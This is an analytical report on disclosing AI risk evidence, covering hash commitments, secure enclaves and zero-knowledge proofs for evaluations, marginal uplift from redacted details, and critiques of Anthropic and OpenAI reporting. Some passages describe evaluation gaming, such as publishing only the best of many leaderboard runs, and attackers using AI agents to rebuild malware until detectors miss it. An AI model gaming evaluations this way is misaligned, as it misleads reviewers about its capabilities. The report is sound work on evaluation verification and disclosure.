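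The two sides reached an agreement in September, but it has not produced the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that by early November the Office of the National Cyber Director had written to Protect Democracy declining to hand over key documents. State laws on what developers may redact do not help, because the document belongs to the White House. The accord that six companies signed with the president in late September does not help either, because it deals with the companies' own controls and auditors.

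The government's main civilian testing centre now publishes less as well. By May the centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. It also published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro that month. By November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, it had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people hope that this closeness to the president will bring the centre more influence and money. Critics fear that political officials could soften its findings, and if the centre publishes nothing, readers will have no earlier version to compare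 them with.

### The change in GPT-5's rating

A risk rating can hide evidence that emerges after a model's release, as happened with GPT-5. In July 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had internally flagged the model as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after release, but the company lowered the rating that autumn, according to The Decoder's summary, *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*.

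OpenAI published its original rating in the *GPT-5* system card, which treated the reasoning version of the model as High in biology and chemistry. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm and called the rating a precaution. Readers in August 2025 therefore knew that OpenAI was uncertain and had added safeguards. The Decoder's summary does not include OpenAI's reason for the later change or a reply from the company.

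Finding harmful answers does not necessarily conflict with lowering the rating. The rating is about what a model can do, whereas harmful answers from a released product show that its safeguards sometimes fail. OpenAI might have run better tests of the model's ability and concluded that it fell short of High. But the answers were also evidence about ability. Employees said that even high-school biology students could follow some of the step-by-step guides, which is troubling because High is defined by help to novices. This evidence is not conclusive, since instructions can be easy to follow and still be wrong or leave out the hardest part.

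A reader who saw only the lower rating would probably have concluded that the danger was smaller than OpenAI had feared. The reader could not have known that staff were still finding bad answers, or that executives reportedly told them the models should not refuse too often because this might obstruct health researchers. That concern is reasonable, but it also suits a company that wants people to use its product. The lower rating matters in practice because the framework no longer requires the safeguards it sets for models rated High, even if the company chooses to keep them.

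OpenAI could have explained the change without describing any of the answers. It could have published a dated notice with the old and new ratings, whether the change came from new test results or a reinterpretation of old ones, and how many harmful answers staff had found since release. It could also have disclosed whether any staff responsible for the rating disagreed. An attacker would have learned little from this except that the safeguards were imperfect, while a reviewer would have known which questions to ask.

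The case for confidential evidence also assumes that someone in government has all the relevant information. Hundreds of users reportedly asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. OpenAI suspended their accounts but did not report any of the requests to the authorities, and the law did not require it to. An intelligence agency might have recognised one of those users, but only if OpenAI had passed on the name.

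## The case for proving a claim without showing the evidence

Readers who see only a verdict have to trust whoever issued it. Cryptography can replace part of that trust with a check that any reader can run while the evidence stays secret. A commitment fixes the contents of a document before anyone else reads it. Protected hardware lets an evaluator run a secret test on a secret model. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone did a computation correctly without revealing the data used in it.

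### Hash commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the file, or to make two files with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a confidential document today and the document itself next year. Anyone can then hash the document, and if the result matches the published hash, the developer has not changed the document since publishing the hash.

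Suppose the developer in the invented evaluation wants to commit to its 41% score now but reveal it only after a government agency has run its own test, so that neither result influences the other. If it publishes the hash of "41%", a reader can recover the score in less than a second by hashing every whole-number percentage from 0 to 100 and seeing which of the 101 hashes matches. A verdict of "crossed" or "not crossed" would take at most two guesses.

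The remedy is to add a long random number to the score before hashing and keep that number secret until the reveal. If the number has 256 random bits, a reader trying to guess the score would have to test each of the 101 possible scores with each of 2^256 random numbers, which no computer could do. At the reveal, the developer publishes the score and the random number, and readers hash the pair to check that it matches the published hash. The developer still cannot change its score, because it would need a different pair with the same hash.

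Anthropic has used commitments when reporting software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in other people's software. More than 99% of these were still unpatched, so a full account would have helped attackers exploit them. The team described some flaws in general terms and published 15 hashes of reports and working demonstrations. It promised to replace each hash with the underlying document within 135 days of telling the affected party.

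Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a commitment proves nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty". They don't mention adding random data. Leaving it out is probably safe for a report several pages long, since nobody could guess its exact wording. But a short report in a standard format might be guessable, and adding a random number takes almost no effort.

The company has since turned the idea into a public ledger, its vulnerability dashboard, which listed 7,349 hashes as of November 2 (Anthropic, 2026). Before Anthropic reports a flaw to the software's maintainers, the ledger shows only the hash and a date. It adds the severity after the report is sent, and the name of the software and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. Anthropic marks withdrawn entries but leaves their hashes in place. If hashes could be removed, a developer could commit to several contradictory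 predictions, reveal the one that came true and quietly delete the rest.

The dates are less reliable because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or listed the hash. To establish when an entry first bound Anthropic, a reader needs a copy of the ledger saved by someone else or a timestamp from an outside service.

The hashes also don't show that the flaws are real. Anthropic relies on outside security firms for that, and they had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). The other 367 would have produced equally valid hashes. Anthropic sent another 3,225 findings to maintainers without this check and warns that some may be false alarms.

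A developer could use the same method for a redacted risk report by publishing the hash of the full version alongside it. If a regulator or court later obtained the full version, it could use the hash to confirm that the developer had not changed the text since. Such guarantees hold only while the underlying algorithms remain secure, and according to Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, Mythos Preview has found an improved attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme.

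### Secret tests on secret models

An evaluator who sends questions to a developer's model normally reveals them to the developer, which might then train on them, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but developers rarely hand over their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Protected hardware, also called a secure enclave, can address both problems.

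1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise that chip's digital signature.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the company that owns the computer cannot read it. The chip also hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash.
3. The developer and the evaluator each check the signature and compare the hash with that of the software they agreed to run.
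4. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions.
5. The software runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

The third step works only if both sides can inspect the software. But each side may want to keep some of its own code secret, and hidden code could copy the other side's secrets out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide some code if that code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

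The first trials were tiny. In 2024 OpenMined, which develops privacy software, worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute to test GPT-2, a model from 2019, on five rows of a biology dataset. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, then ran three standard benchmarks on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Their enclave could use only ordinary processors, and the test cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on a graphics chip without an enclave. The same number of processor cores without an enclave cost $2.61, so the slower processors raised the cost about 22-fold and the enclave slightly more than doubled it.

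The compressed model also scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the full version, although the two set-ups differed in other ways. In a test for dangerous abilities, a lower score like this would make the model look safer than it is. Schnabl and colleagues have the enclave sign a record that links the compressed model to the original, but the record does not show that the two are equally capable. They expected enclaves with graphics chips to reduce the extra cost to perhaps five times.

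In their design, the enclave publishes the result with a hash of the model. A customer who later uses a model in another enclave can check that it is the one the auditor tested, so a developer could not pass the audit with one model and sell another.

Trask and colleagues next tested a commercial model, Google's smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip in Google's cloud. The questions came from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, and no model had been exposed to them before. They covered subjects including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate secret test on the same model. The paper puts the computing overhead below 5%, but that figure comes from an article NVIDIA published in 2023, not from this trial. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements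 and code review now take more effort than the computing.

An enclave is supposed to keep secrets from the cloud company unless that company colludes with the chip's manufacturer. Google was the cloud company in this trial, but it also owned the model and was not supposed to see the questions. Google's services signed and checked the report on the enclave's software, and the evaluators could not inspect all of the model's code because some of it was proprietary. AVERI, the research institute that held the questions, knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. A rival cloud company would have been a more convincing host, but Google would then have had to trust a competitor to host its weights.

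The trial also released more than a signed score, since AVERI staff decrypted and marked the model's answers. If the questions were about weapons, someone on the evaluator's side would read any dangerous advice the model gave.

Enclaves can also fail. Schnabl and colleagues list several published attacks on them, and users have to trust the manufacturer in any case. Running the test on chips from two manufacturers would make a false result harder to produce, since an attacker would have to compromise both. But it would make the secrets less safe, because breaking either enclave would expose them. Model size is also a limit, because the largest models need many chips working together. Trask and colleagues name this as their next step.

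Even so, the method could help where redaction and outside review cannot. A government agency with secret questions about nuclear weapons could test a model without showing the developer the questions or asking for the weights. The agency would first have to be willing, and legally able, to load restricted data onto a chip in a commercial data centre.

### Comparing warheads without learning their design

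Arms inspectors have a similar problem with physical objects. A country that agrees to dismantle a nuclear warhead must convince inspectors that the warhead is real without revealing how it works. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *Nature*, based on the zero-knowledge proofs that cryptographers had developed in the 1980s.

*ZKPs* (2020), a review of such methods, explains the comparison using photographic film. The inspector checks whether an object matches one already accepted as genuine. The host country first records the negative of the genuine object's image on two films and seals them in boxes. The inspector decides which box goes behind which object. Radiation passing through each object then adds a positive image to the negative. If the object matches, the two images cancel out and leave the film a uniform grey, which reveals nothing about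 the design.

A host with a fake could try to cheat by preparing one film with the fake's negative. This would work only if the inspector placed that film behind the fake, and the chance of that is one half. If the host must prepare new films and the inspector chooses again each round, the chance of cheating undetected falls to 1 in 1,024 after 10 rounds and about 1 in a million after 20. If the host passes every round, the inspector becomes nearly certain that the host is not cheating, without ever seeing an image of the warhead. This secrecy holds only when the objects match, because the image left by a mismatch could reveal how they differ.

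*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reported an experiment with ordinary metal objects instead of warheads. The equipment could confirm that two objects were the same without revealing their shape or composition. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) applies the idea to records. It describes a software prototype that combines cryptographic commitments with zero-knowledge proofs so that countries can track warheads under a treaty without disclosing sensitive operational data. The prototype has run in simulation but not under a real treaty.

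The comparison shows only that two objects are alike. If both are fakes, both films come out grey. Inspectors therefore need some other reason to believe the first object is genuine, such as having picked it at random from a missile in service.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of test results

For an AI model, the prover shows that a particular set of secret weights produced a particular answer to a particular question. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) set out the steps in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. The developer first converts the model into a long list of arithmetic relations that must hold if the model has run correctly. It then runs the test as usual and, for each answer, computes a proof that all the relations hold. Each proof includes a hash of the weights, so readers can see that the same model answered every question. Checking a proof takes far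 less work than making one and does not require the weights.

The developer can publish the proofs with all the answers, which lets outsiders look for problems that the test was not designed to find. For a test about weapons, the answers may be hazardous, so the developer can publish the score without them and add a further proof that the answers yield that score. This takes more computing, and somebody has to audit the code that calculates the score.

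A user can challenge the developer to prove that the product runs on the tested weights, and the developer can produce the proof afterward, so the product need not slow down. Random challenges would make substituting a different model risky. Unlike an enclave, this method does not depend on a chip manufacturer's honesty. Reporting rules cannot stop a dishonest company from inventing a score, but if the cryptography is sound, the company cannot produce a valid proof of a score its model never achieved.

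The obstacle has been the computing resources these proofs require. South and colleagues' proving software needed a 219-gigabyte file for a language model of only 250,000 parameters. Later systems are much more efficient. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, a system from 2024, on a model with 7 billion parameters. *Sable* (2026) handles models of up to 32 billion parameters, but does not yet hide the weights. The largest model in the table is a version of Meta's Llama 4, for which Anthropic's FlashProve produced full zero-knowledge proofs. FlashProve's timings come from *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a rival method.

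| System | Parameters in the model | Time to make a proof | Time to check it | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | 250,000 | 2,781 seconds for one token | 2.69 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds | 2.36 seconds | Yes |
| *Sable* | 32 billion | Roughly 16 to 25 seconds per 1,024 tokens, calculated from its published rate | Not compared here | No |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | 58.8 seconds for one token after a prompt of 1,024 | About 21 seconds | Yes |

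These figures come from different machines and cover different amounts of text, so they are more useful for showing the trend than for ranking the systems. Figures for the same system can also conflict. *Sable* gives a rate for FlashProve that works out at about 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, not 58.8, perhaps because the two papers count different parts of the work. Claims about model size also need care. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents ZK-DeepSeek, but its measurements cover several components of DeepSeek-V3, not the whole model.

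Proving is still much slower than running a model. In the invented evaluation, a model answered 60 questions in each of five runs. If each answer had 500 tokens and each token needed its own 58.8-second proof, one chip would take about 102 days to prove them all. A hundred chips in parallel would take about a day, and a system that could prove a whole answer at once would be faster. A large developer could afford that for a major release.

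Proving the results of tests on AI agents is much further from being practical. An agent may produce millions of tokens and use outside tools, and the proof would have to cover the tools as well. South and colleagues describe the same difficulty with tests in which a model writes code, because the developer would also have to prove what happened when the code ran.

Developers can make proofs faster by proving less. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes committing to all the intermediate steps of a computation, then opening a few for inspection. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check about 12, but each proof reveals some of the model's weights. That could suit a developer that has already published its weights, but not one that wants to keep them secret.

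### The parts that need a human reviewer

Protected hardware and zero-knowledge proofs can show that a particular test produced a particular result. A commitment shows only that nobody has altered the record since its hash was published. None of the three can show that the test was well designed or that the testers examined the model fully. A developer could write 60 irrelevant questions, mark them with a faulty answer key and still prove that its model scored 5%. South and colleagues say that a proven result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself", and that a score on a private benchmark means nothing without further information about the benchmark.

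A developer could also choose which result to prove. Trask and colleagues cite a company that tested 27 private versions of its model on a public leaderboard and then published the best score. A proof of that score would have been valid. Readers also need to know the test settings. *Evaluation Cards* found that 96.5% of the published results it examined lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce them. Even a proven score would mislead a reader who did not know that the model's safety refusals had been left on.

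| Part of the evaluation | What cryptography can show | What a human reviewer has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Nobody changed them after a certain date | Whether they match the threat model |
| Answer key | The software used the agreed key | Whether the key is right |
| Model | The tested weights are the ones in the product | Whether testers drew out its best performance |
| Written answers | The model really gave them | What mark they deserve |
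| Pass mark | The developer fixed it before testing | Whether it is a sensible level of concern |
| Full set of tests | The developer revealed every result it had committed to | Whether it ran other tests without committing to them |
| Enclave software | The agreed program ran | Whether the program is free of leaks and errors |

One review of the questions and answer key could serve many evaluations. A specialist with the necessary clearance could read a secret test once, publish an opinion on it and sign the test's hash. Any number of developers could then run their models on that test inside protected hardware, and readers could use the hash to confirm that each model was given the questions the specialist approved. The specialist would need to review the test again only if the evaluator changed it or models became too good for it. Someone would still have to judge separately, for every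 model, how hard the developer's testers had tried.

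## How much a published detail helps an attacker

Anyone who cuts passages from a risk disclosure has to estimate how much each one would help an attacker. A passage can describe something very dangerous and still add nothing to what attackers already have. The useful quantity is the marginal uplift, which compares two probabilities:

*marginal uplift = chance of success with the disclosure − chance of success without it*

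In both cases, the attacker also has everything else available, including textbooks, scientific papers, hired help and AI systems. Editors easily forget the second probability, because a frightening passage makes them think about what a reader could do with it rather than what that reader could do without it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A small group has a 50% chance of forming a workable plan, a 20% chance of solving a technical problem, a 10% chance of doing the hands-on work correctly and a 50% chance of avoiding discovery. If the group must do all four and the chances are independent, it succeeds 0.5% of the time. If a developer published a passage that raised the chance of solving the technical problem to 60%, the group's overall chance would rise to 1.5%, a marginal uplift of one percentage point.

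Now suppose a scientific paper already contains the same facts, and 90% of such groups would find and understand it. Their average chance without the developer's passage is then 1.4%, so the uplift falls to 0.1 percentage points. If an AI system would also give the answer to half of the groups that missed the paper, the uplift falls to 0.05 points.

AI can also make a disclosure more dangerous. Suppose the facts are not public and no AI system can supply them, but one can coach the group through the hands-on work, raising its chance of succeeding at that work from 10% to 20%. With that coaching, the passage raises the group's overall chance of success from 1% to 3%.

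| Situation | Chance without the passage | Chance with it | Marginal uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else has published the facts | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1 point |
| 90% of groups would find them in a public paper | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.1 points |
| AI also tells half of the remaining groups | 1.45% | 1.5% | 0.05 points |
| The facts are not public, but AI helps with the hands-on work | 1% | 3% | 2 points |

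Better AI therefore makes withholding a fact pointless if the AI supplies that fact, but if the AI removes a different obstacle, the fact becomes more valuable to an attacker. The passage triples the chance of success in both the first and last rows, but the uplift is twice as large in the last, so a claim that something "triples the risk" means little without the starting figure.

The test also leaves out people who would not otherwise have tried. Suppose 20 groups would attempt the attack anyway, each with the 1.4% chance of success in the second row. The expected number of successes is 0.28. If the disclosure raises each group's chance to 1.5% and also prompts five more groups to try, the expected number rises to 0.375. Better-informed attackers account for only 0.02 of the increase, and the new groups account for the other 0.075. Because of this attention hazard, "the facts are already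 public" is a good but incomplete argument for disclosure.

Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely for a real weapon. But an editor who applies the test has to name the obstacle a passage would help an attacker overcome and say where else the attacker could get the same help.

### The 2005 paper on the milk supply

In 2005 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and the US government disagreed over how much one paper would help a terrorist. Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University had modelled the deaths and economic losses that would follow if someone poisoned the American milk supply. The journal planned to publish their paper on May 25 but delayed it to consider objections from the health department, according to BioEd Online.

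Progressive Grocer's *Despite NAS Concerns, Nation's Got Safe Milk, Says Industry* reported that Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the department, had written to the Academy's president that the paper was a "road map for terrorists" and that publishing it was not in the country's interest. HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism* adds the complaint that the department, not the Academy, would have to deal with any dire consequences.

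The journal published the paper in late June without substantive changes. The Academy's president, Bruce Alberts, explained why in an accompanying editorial, *Modeling attacks on the food supply* (2005), using what amounts to the marginal-uplift test. He wrote that a terrorist would learn nothing useful from the paper about quantities and that any other important information in it was "already immediately available" to anyone with web access, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Shows How Terrorists Could Use Milk to Kill*.

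Alberts and Simonson were partly answering different questions. Alberts asked whether any single fact was new, but a road map can consist entirely of public facts and still save its reader the work of finding, selecting and ordering them. In the worked example, Alberts's argument amounts to assuming that 100% of groups would find the facts unaided. That is reasonable for well-organised groups but generous for careless ones. To show that the paper was dangerous, the department would have had to identify some part of the compilation that terrorists probably could not have done themselves.

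Alberts also argued that publication would help defenders. He thought there was "everything to be gained" by alerting the public and state governments, which could help the federal government get every milk processor to adopt safer pasteurization (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). According to the school's article, removing the threat would cost one cent per half-gallon of milk. Wein and Liu argued in the paper that voluntary federal guidelines were too weak for a threat this severe and that the government should force other food industries to assess their own supply chains.

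Wein acknowledged that some processors had changed their methods since the attacks of September 2001, so the paper's original estimate of deaths might be too high. Those changes make the paper less useful to an attacker, and they also make its warning less necessary. The DNA-screening team waited for a fix before publishing, whereas Wein and Liu published partly to prompt one. Publishing before a fix is easier to justify when those responsible know about the danger and are acting too slowly.

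The Academy recommended the paper as a case study for a new biosecurity advisory board. It is a useful case because each side's claim is still hard to prove. Even if nobody ever attacked the milk supply, that would not show publication was safe, because such attacks are rare with or without a paper to guide them.

### Can AI fill in what an editor removed?

Redaction works only if a reader who sees the surrounding text cannot work out what is missing. A capable AI system might suggest the missing step, or collect scattered public facts that together reveal it. How much this helps an attacker depends on how easily the attacker can check the system's guesses.

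Checking whether an attack works is easiest in software. When a company publishes a fix for a flaw, the fix also shows where the flaw was, and attackers try to build a working attack before every customer has installed the fix. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company found between December 2025 and August 2026, lists this race among the methods of criminals who used AI to attack many targets quickly. It also describes a Russian espionage group that had AI agents monitor whether security products could detect its malicious software and rebuild it until none did. The group did not need to understand why one version had failed before trying the next, because each trial was quick and took few resources.

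The company also describes attempts to reconstruct hidden information about physical products. The same espionage group stole the software kit for a drone's vision system and, within several days, worked out its design, parts list and suppliers, as well as details of an unannounced product. In another case, a researcher in China used Claude to weigh public clues about a component in a foreign weapon and its supplier, both of which the manufacturer had tried to hide. Anthropic does not confirm that the researcher's answer was right. An Iranian group compiled handbooks on US naval forces from photo captions, transponder signals and other open sources, the kind of assembly that Simonson feared.

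These cases show that attackers use AI in this way, but not how often it works. Anthropic chose them because they were the most notable it had found, and it has much less information about failed attempts on other companies' models. To measure the success rate properly, researchers would give AI systems a fixed set of public flaw descriptions, count the working attacks they produced, and report the cost of failed attempts as well as successful ones. They could publish both figures without publishing the attacks.

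Even a vague description of an unpatched flaw may reveal too much if an AI system can search for the missing details and test what it finds. This favours publishing only a hash at first, as Anthropic does in its ledger of software flaws, because a hash gives the system no details to start from.

Biology differs mainly in how long it takes to test a guess. Suppose an AI system offers 20 plausible candidates for a redacted step and one of them is correct. A programmer could try 20 versions of an attack on a copy of the target in minutes. If each laboratory trial takes three weeks and a group runs one at a time, it will need about 32 weeks on average to reach the right candidate. That assumes the group can recognise success and never discards the right candidate because of a botched trial. These numbers are invented too, but a list of good guesses helps an attacker much less when each one takes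 weeks to test. The delay would be shorter for a skilled team that can run trials in parallel, and for everyone if laboratories automated more of the work.

A developer can measure how well its redactions work. Before publishing a redacted passage, it could ask a strong model with its refusals switched off to restore the missing text from the public version, and have a specialist mark the answers. If the model often succeeds, the developer has to cut more or accept that the information was never really secret. It would have to repeat the test as models improved, although it could not take back anything already published.

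### The trial with 153 laboratory novices

The best evidence on how much a beginner gains from information comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had called for experiments with clear controls and realistic conditions. Hong and colleagues provided both by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI. The difference in performance between the two groups directly measures the marginal uplift from AI.

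The participants, mostly undergraduates, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, let them try as often as they liked, and had them pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Those in the AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally screen conversations. The people judging whether tasks had succeeded did not know which group a participant was in.

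Three of the five tasks made up the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (just short of statistical significance) |
| Success at a typical task, estimated afterwards from all five | Not applicable | Not applicable | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

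The first result does not show that AI was useless. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead. The interval is compatible with AI changing the completion rate from the internet group's 6.6% to anywhere between about 1.6% and about 17%. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results from all five tasks. This analysis gave an 85.5% probability that AI helps at least a little with a typical task, but they chose the method after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they registered in advance.

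The AI group also made more partial progress. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. It also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. But in the task that required participants to choose specific pieces of DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others and were right about as often. One would expect this if AI quickly produces plausible guesses and the user cannot tell which are correct.

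The internet group may be more instructive for disclosure. Its members could use any protocol, paper, forum or video on the open web. They also had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find and pay for, yet 71 of the 76 failed to complete the sequence. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because they could watch someone perform the techniques. If all these resources, plus weeks of conversation with an AI system, made at most a modest difference, one more paragraph in a model report would probably give little help to a novice working alone.

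The argument does not extend to people who already have the laboratory skills. In the worked example, difficulty with the hands-on work limits every group to a tenth of its potential, whatever it reads. A trained virologist does not have this limit and might lack only one fact. Real attackers could also work in teams, hire help and take more than eight weeks. A developer that cites this trial to justify publishing more detail should therefore say that its threat model is about novices.

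The other limitation is that the models in the trial date from mid-2025, and AI has improved greatly since. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models. Current models might make fewer errors in the DNA task, which was one of the hardest for the participants. Only another trial could show whether they would also help with a lack of hands-on practice.

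### Anthropic's September 2026 report on biological misuse

Anthropic's September 10 misuse report covers seven kinds of harm, from fraud to conventional weapons. Its biology section describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support weapons development. Anthropic says that, as far as it knows, no private company had published such evidence before. It does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

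| Subject | What Anthropic published | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| The research | Its general aim, and the virus or family of viruses in three cases | The exact agents and techniques |
| The people | That they were working scientists, and that one project was meant for a military research institute | Names, institutions and countries |
| Claude's part | Which models they used and for what, such as planning studies or drafting a grant application | The conversations |
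| The safeguards | Which work the biological filter blocked, and that one operator was back within days of a ban | Which rival model received the requests that Claude refused, and whether it answered |
| A 30-day search of accounts linked to hostile states' institutions | About 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science | How many of them caused concern |

The biological facts are nearly harmless by the marginal-uplift test, because knowing that scientists somewhere study a well-known virus does not help anyone alter it. Anthropic says it withheld the specific agents, yet it names a virus or virus family in three cases, so it apparently chose to withhold strains, toxins and methods. An attacker would probably learn more from the account of which research the filter does not try to stop. Anthropic had a reason to include that account, because it supports the company's argument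 that filters alone cannot separate medicine from weapons and that only verified users should have access to the strongest biological abilities.

Anthropic says it withheld the scientists' identities because naming them or their laboratories could expose them to harm, which is a concern about their safety rather than about weapons. Volz adds in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company's uncertainty about the scientists' aims was also part of the reason.

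The cyber sections are much more detailed. They list web addresses, the names of malicious programs and other traces of an attack, and ABC7 Los Angeles' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) notes that the report includes snippets of malicious code and prompts. The extra detail makes sense for the addresses and traces, because a company can use them to block an attacker the same day. The code snippets need a separate justification, because they might help an attacker and may not be necessary for defense. In a fraud case, Anthropic published the traces it thought would be useful to everyone and sent others directly to Apple and Google.

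Several critics thought the biology section left out what they needed to judge it. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody could tell from it whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme. He would want to see the researchers' publications, their institutions' affiliations and their funding, which Anthropic withheld. Another expert, who asked Gounder for anonymity, thought the cases could be legitimate scientists getting around a regional block to use the same tools as their American and European colleagues.

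Others objected to the tone. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told *Science* that many, if not all, of the experiments were basic biology, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them, but regretted that no US policy required such work.

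With so little context, some readers took the report to claim more than it did. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said that scientists had used the models "to develop biological weapons". Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* described all 35 or so research efforts as potentially concerning. According to Volz, Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the report before its release, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" at work, a stronger claim than Anthropic had made.

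The cases are also weak evidence of uplift, which Anthropic defines as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", because they have no comparison group. One scientist had Claude draft a complete grant application in about an hour, but nobody knows how long it would have taken without Claude, and writing a grant application is much less than carrying out an experiment. Anthropic itself estimates that Claude's help with the bird flu research was limited and mostly clerical.

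Anthropic could have answered much of the criticism at almost no risk by saying how many of the 35 efforts worried it and whether the scientists in the five cases had published similar work before. To protect the scientists' identities, it could have shown their names to an outside biologist, who would have checked their publication records and reported whether the projects looked out of place.

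## Whether reviewers and buyers can compare systems when details are withheld

A detail that would barely help an attacker may be what a reader needs to compare two systems. Reviewers compare a developer's evidence with a rival's or with the evidence for its previous model, and buyers choose between suppliers. Withholding such details makes both tasks harder, but much of what model reports leave out is unrelated to weapons.

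### Three model reports from spring 2025

In October 2025, Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti published the most careful count so far of what model reports leave out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compares OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro against the STREAM standard. These were among the most detailed reports at the time. Some other companies had published no report on their best models, or too little to grade.

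For most tests, two of the three graders independently checked the report against STREAM, and all three then met to settle disagreements. Only one grader made the first assessment of the Gemini report because time was short. The graders sent their findings to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections. All three had helped write STREAM, so they knew what each criterion meant but had a stake in the standard. They accept that reasonable people could grade some items differently.

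Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives to one another, so at most 23 apply to any one test. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 on a test of laboratory procedures, but only 8 of 22 on a set of long written questions about biological risk. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in the Claude 4 report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. However, 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met in at least one of the three reports. Each company could therefore have improved its report a good deal by adding only the kinds of information that its rivals had already chosen to release.

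Small omissions in the virology results prevent a comparison. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory work. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human scores but no labelled intervals. None of their reports alone lets a reader tell whether a model beat the experts by more than chance.

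Google DeepMind's own chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts to the company's results on six tests. The model beat the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The comparison is rough for virology because the experts took a harder version of the test.

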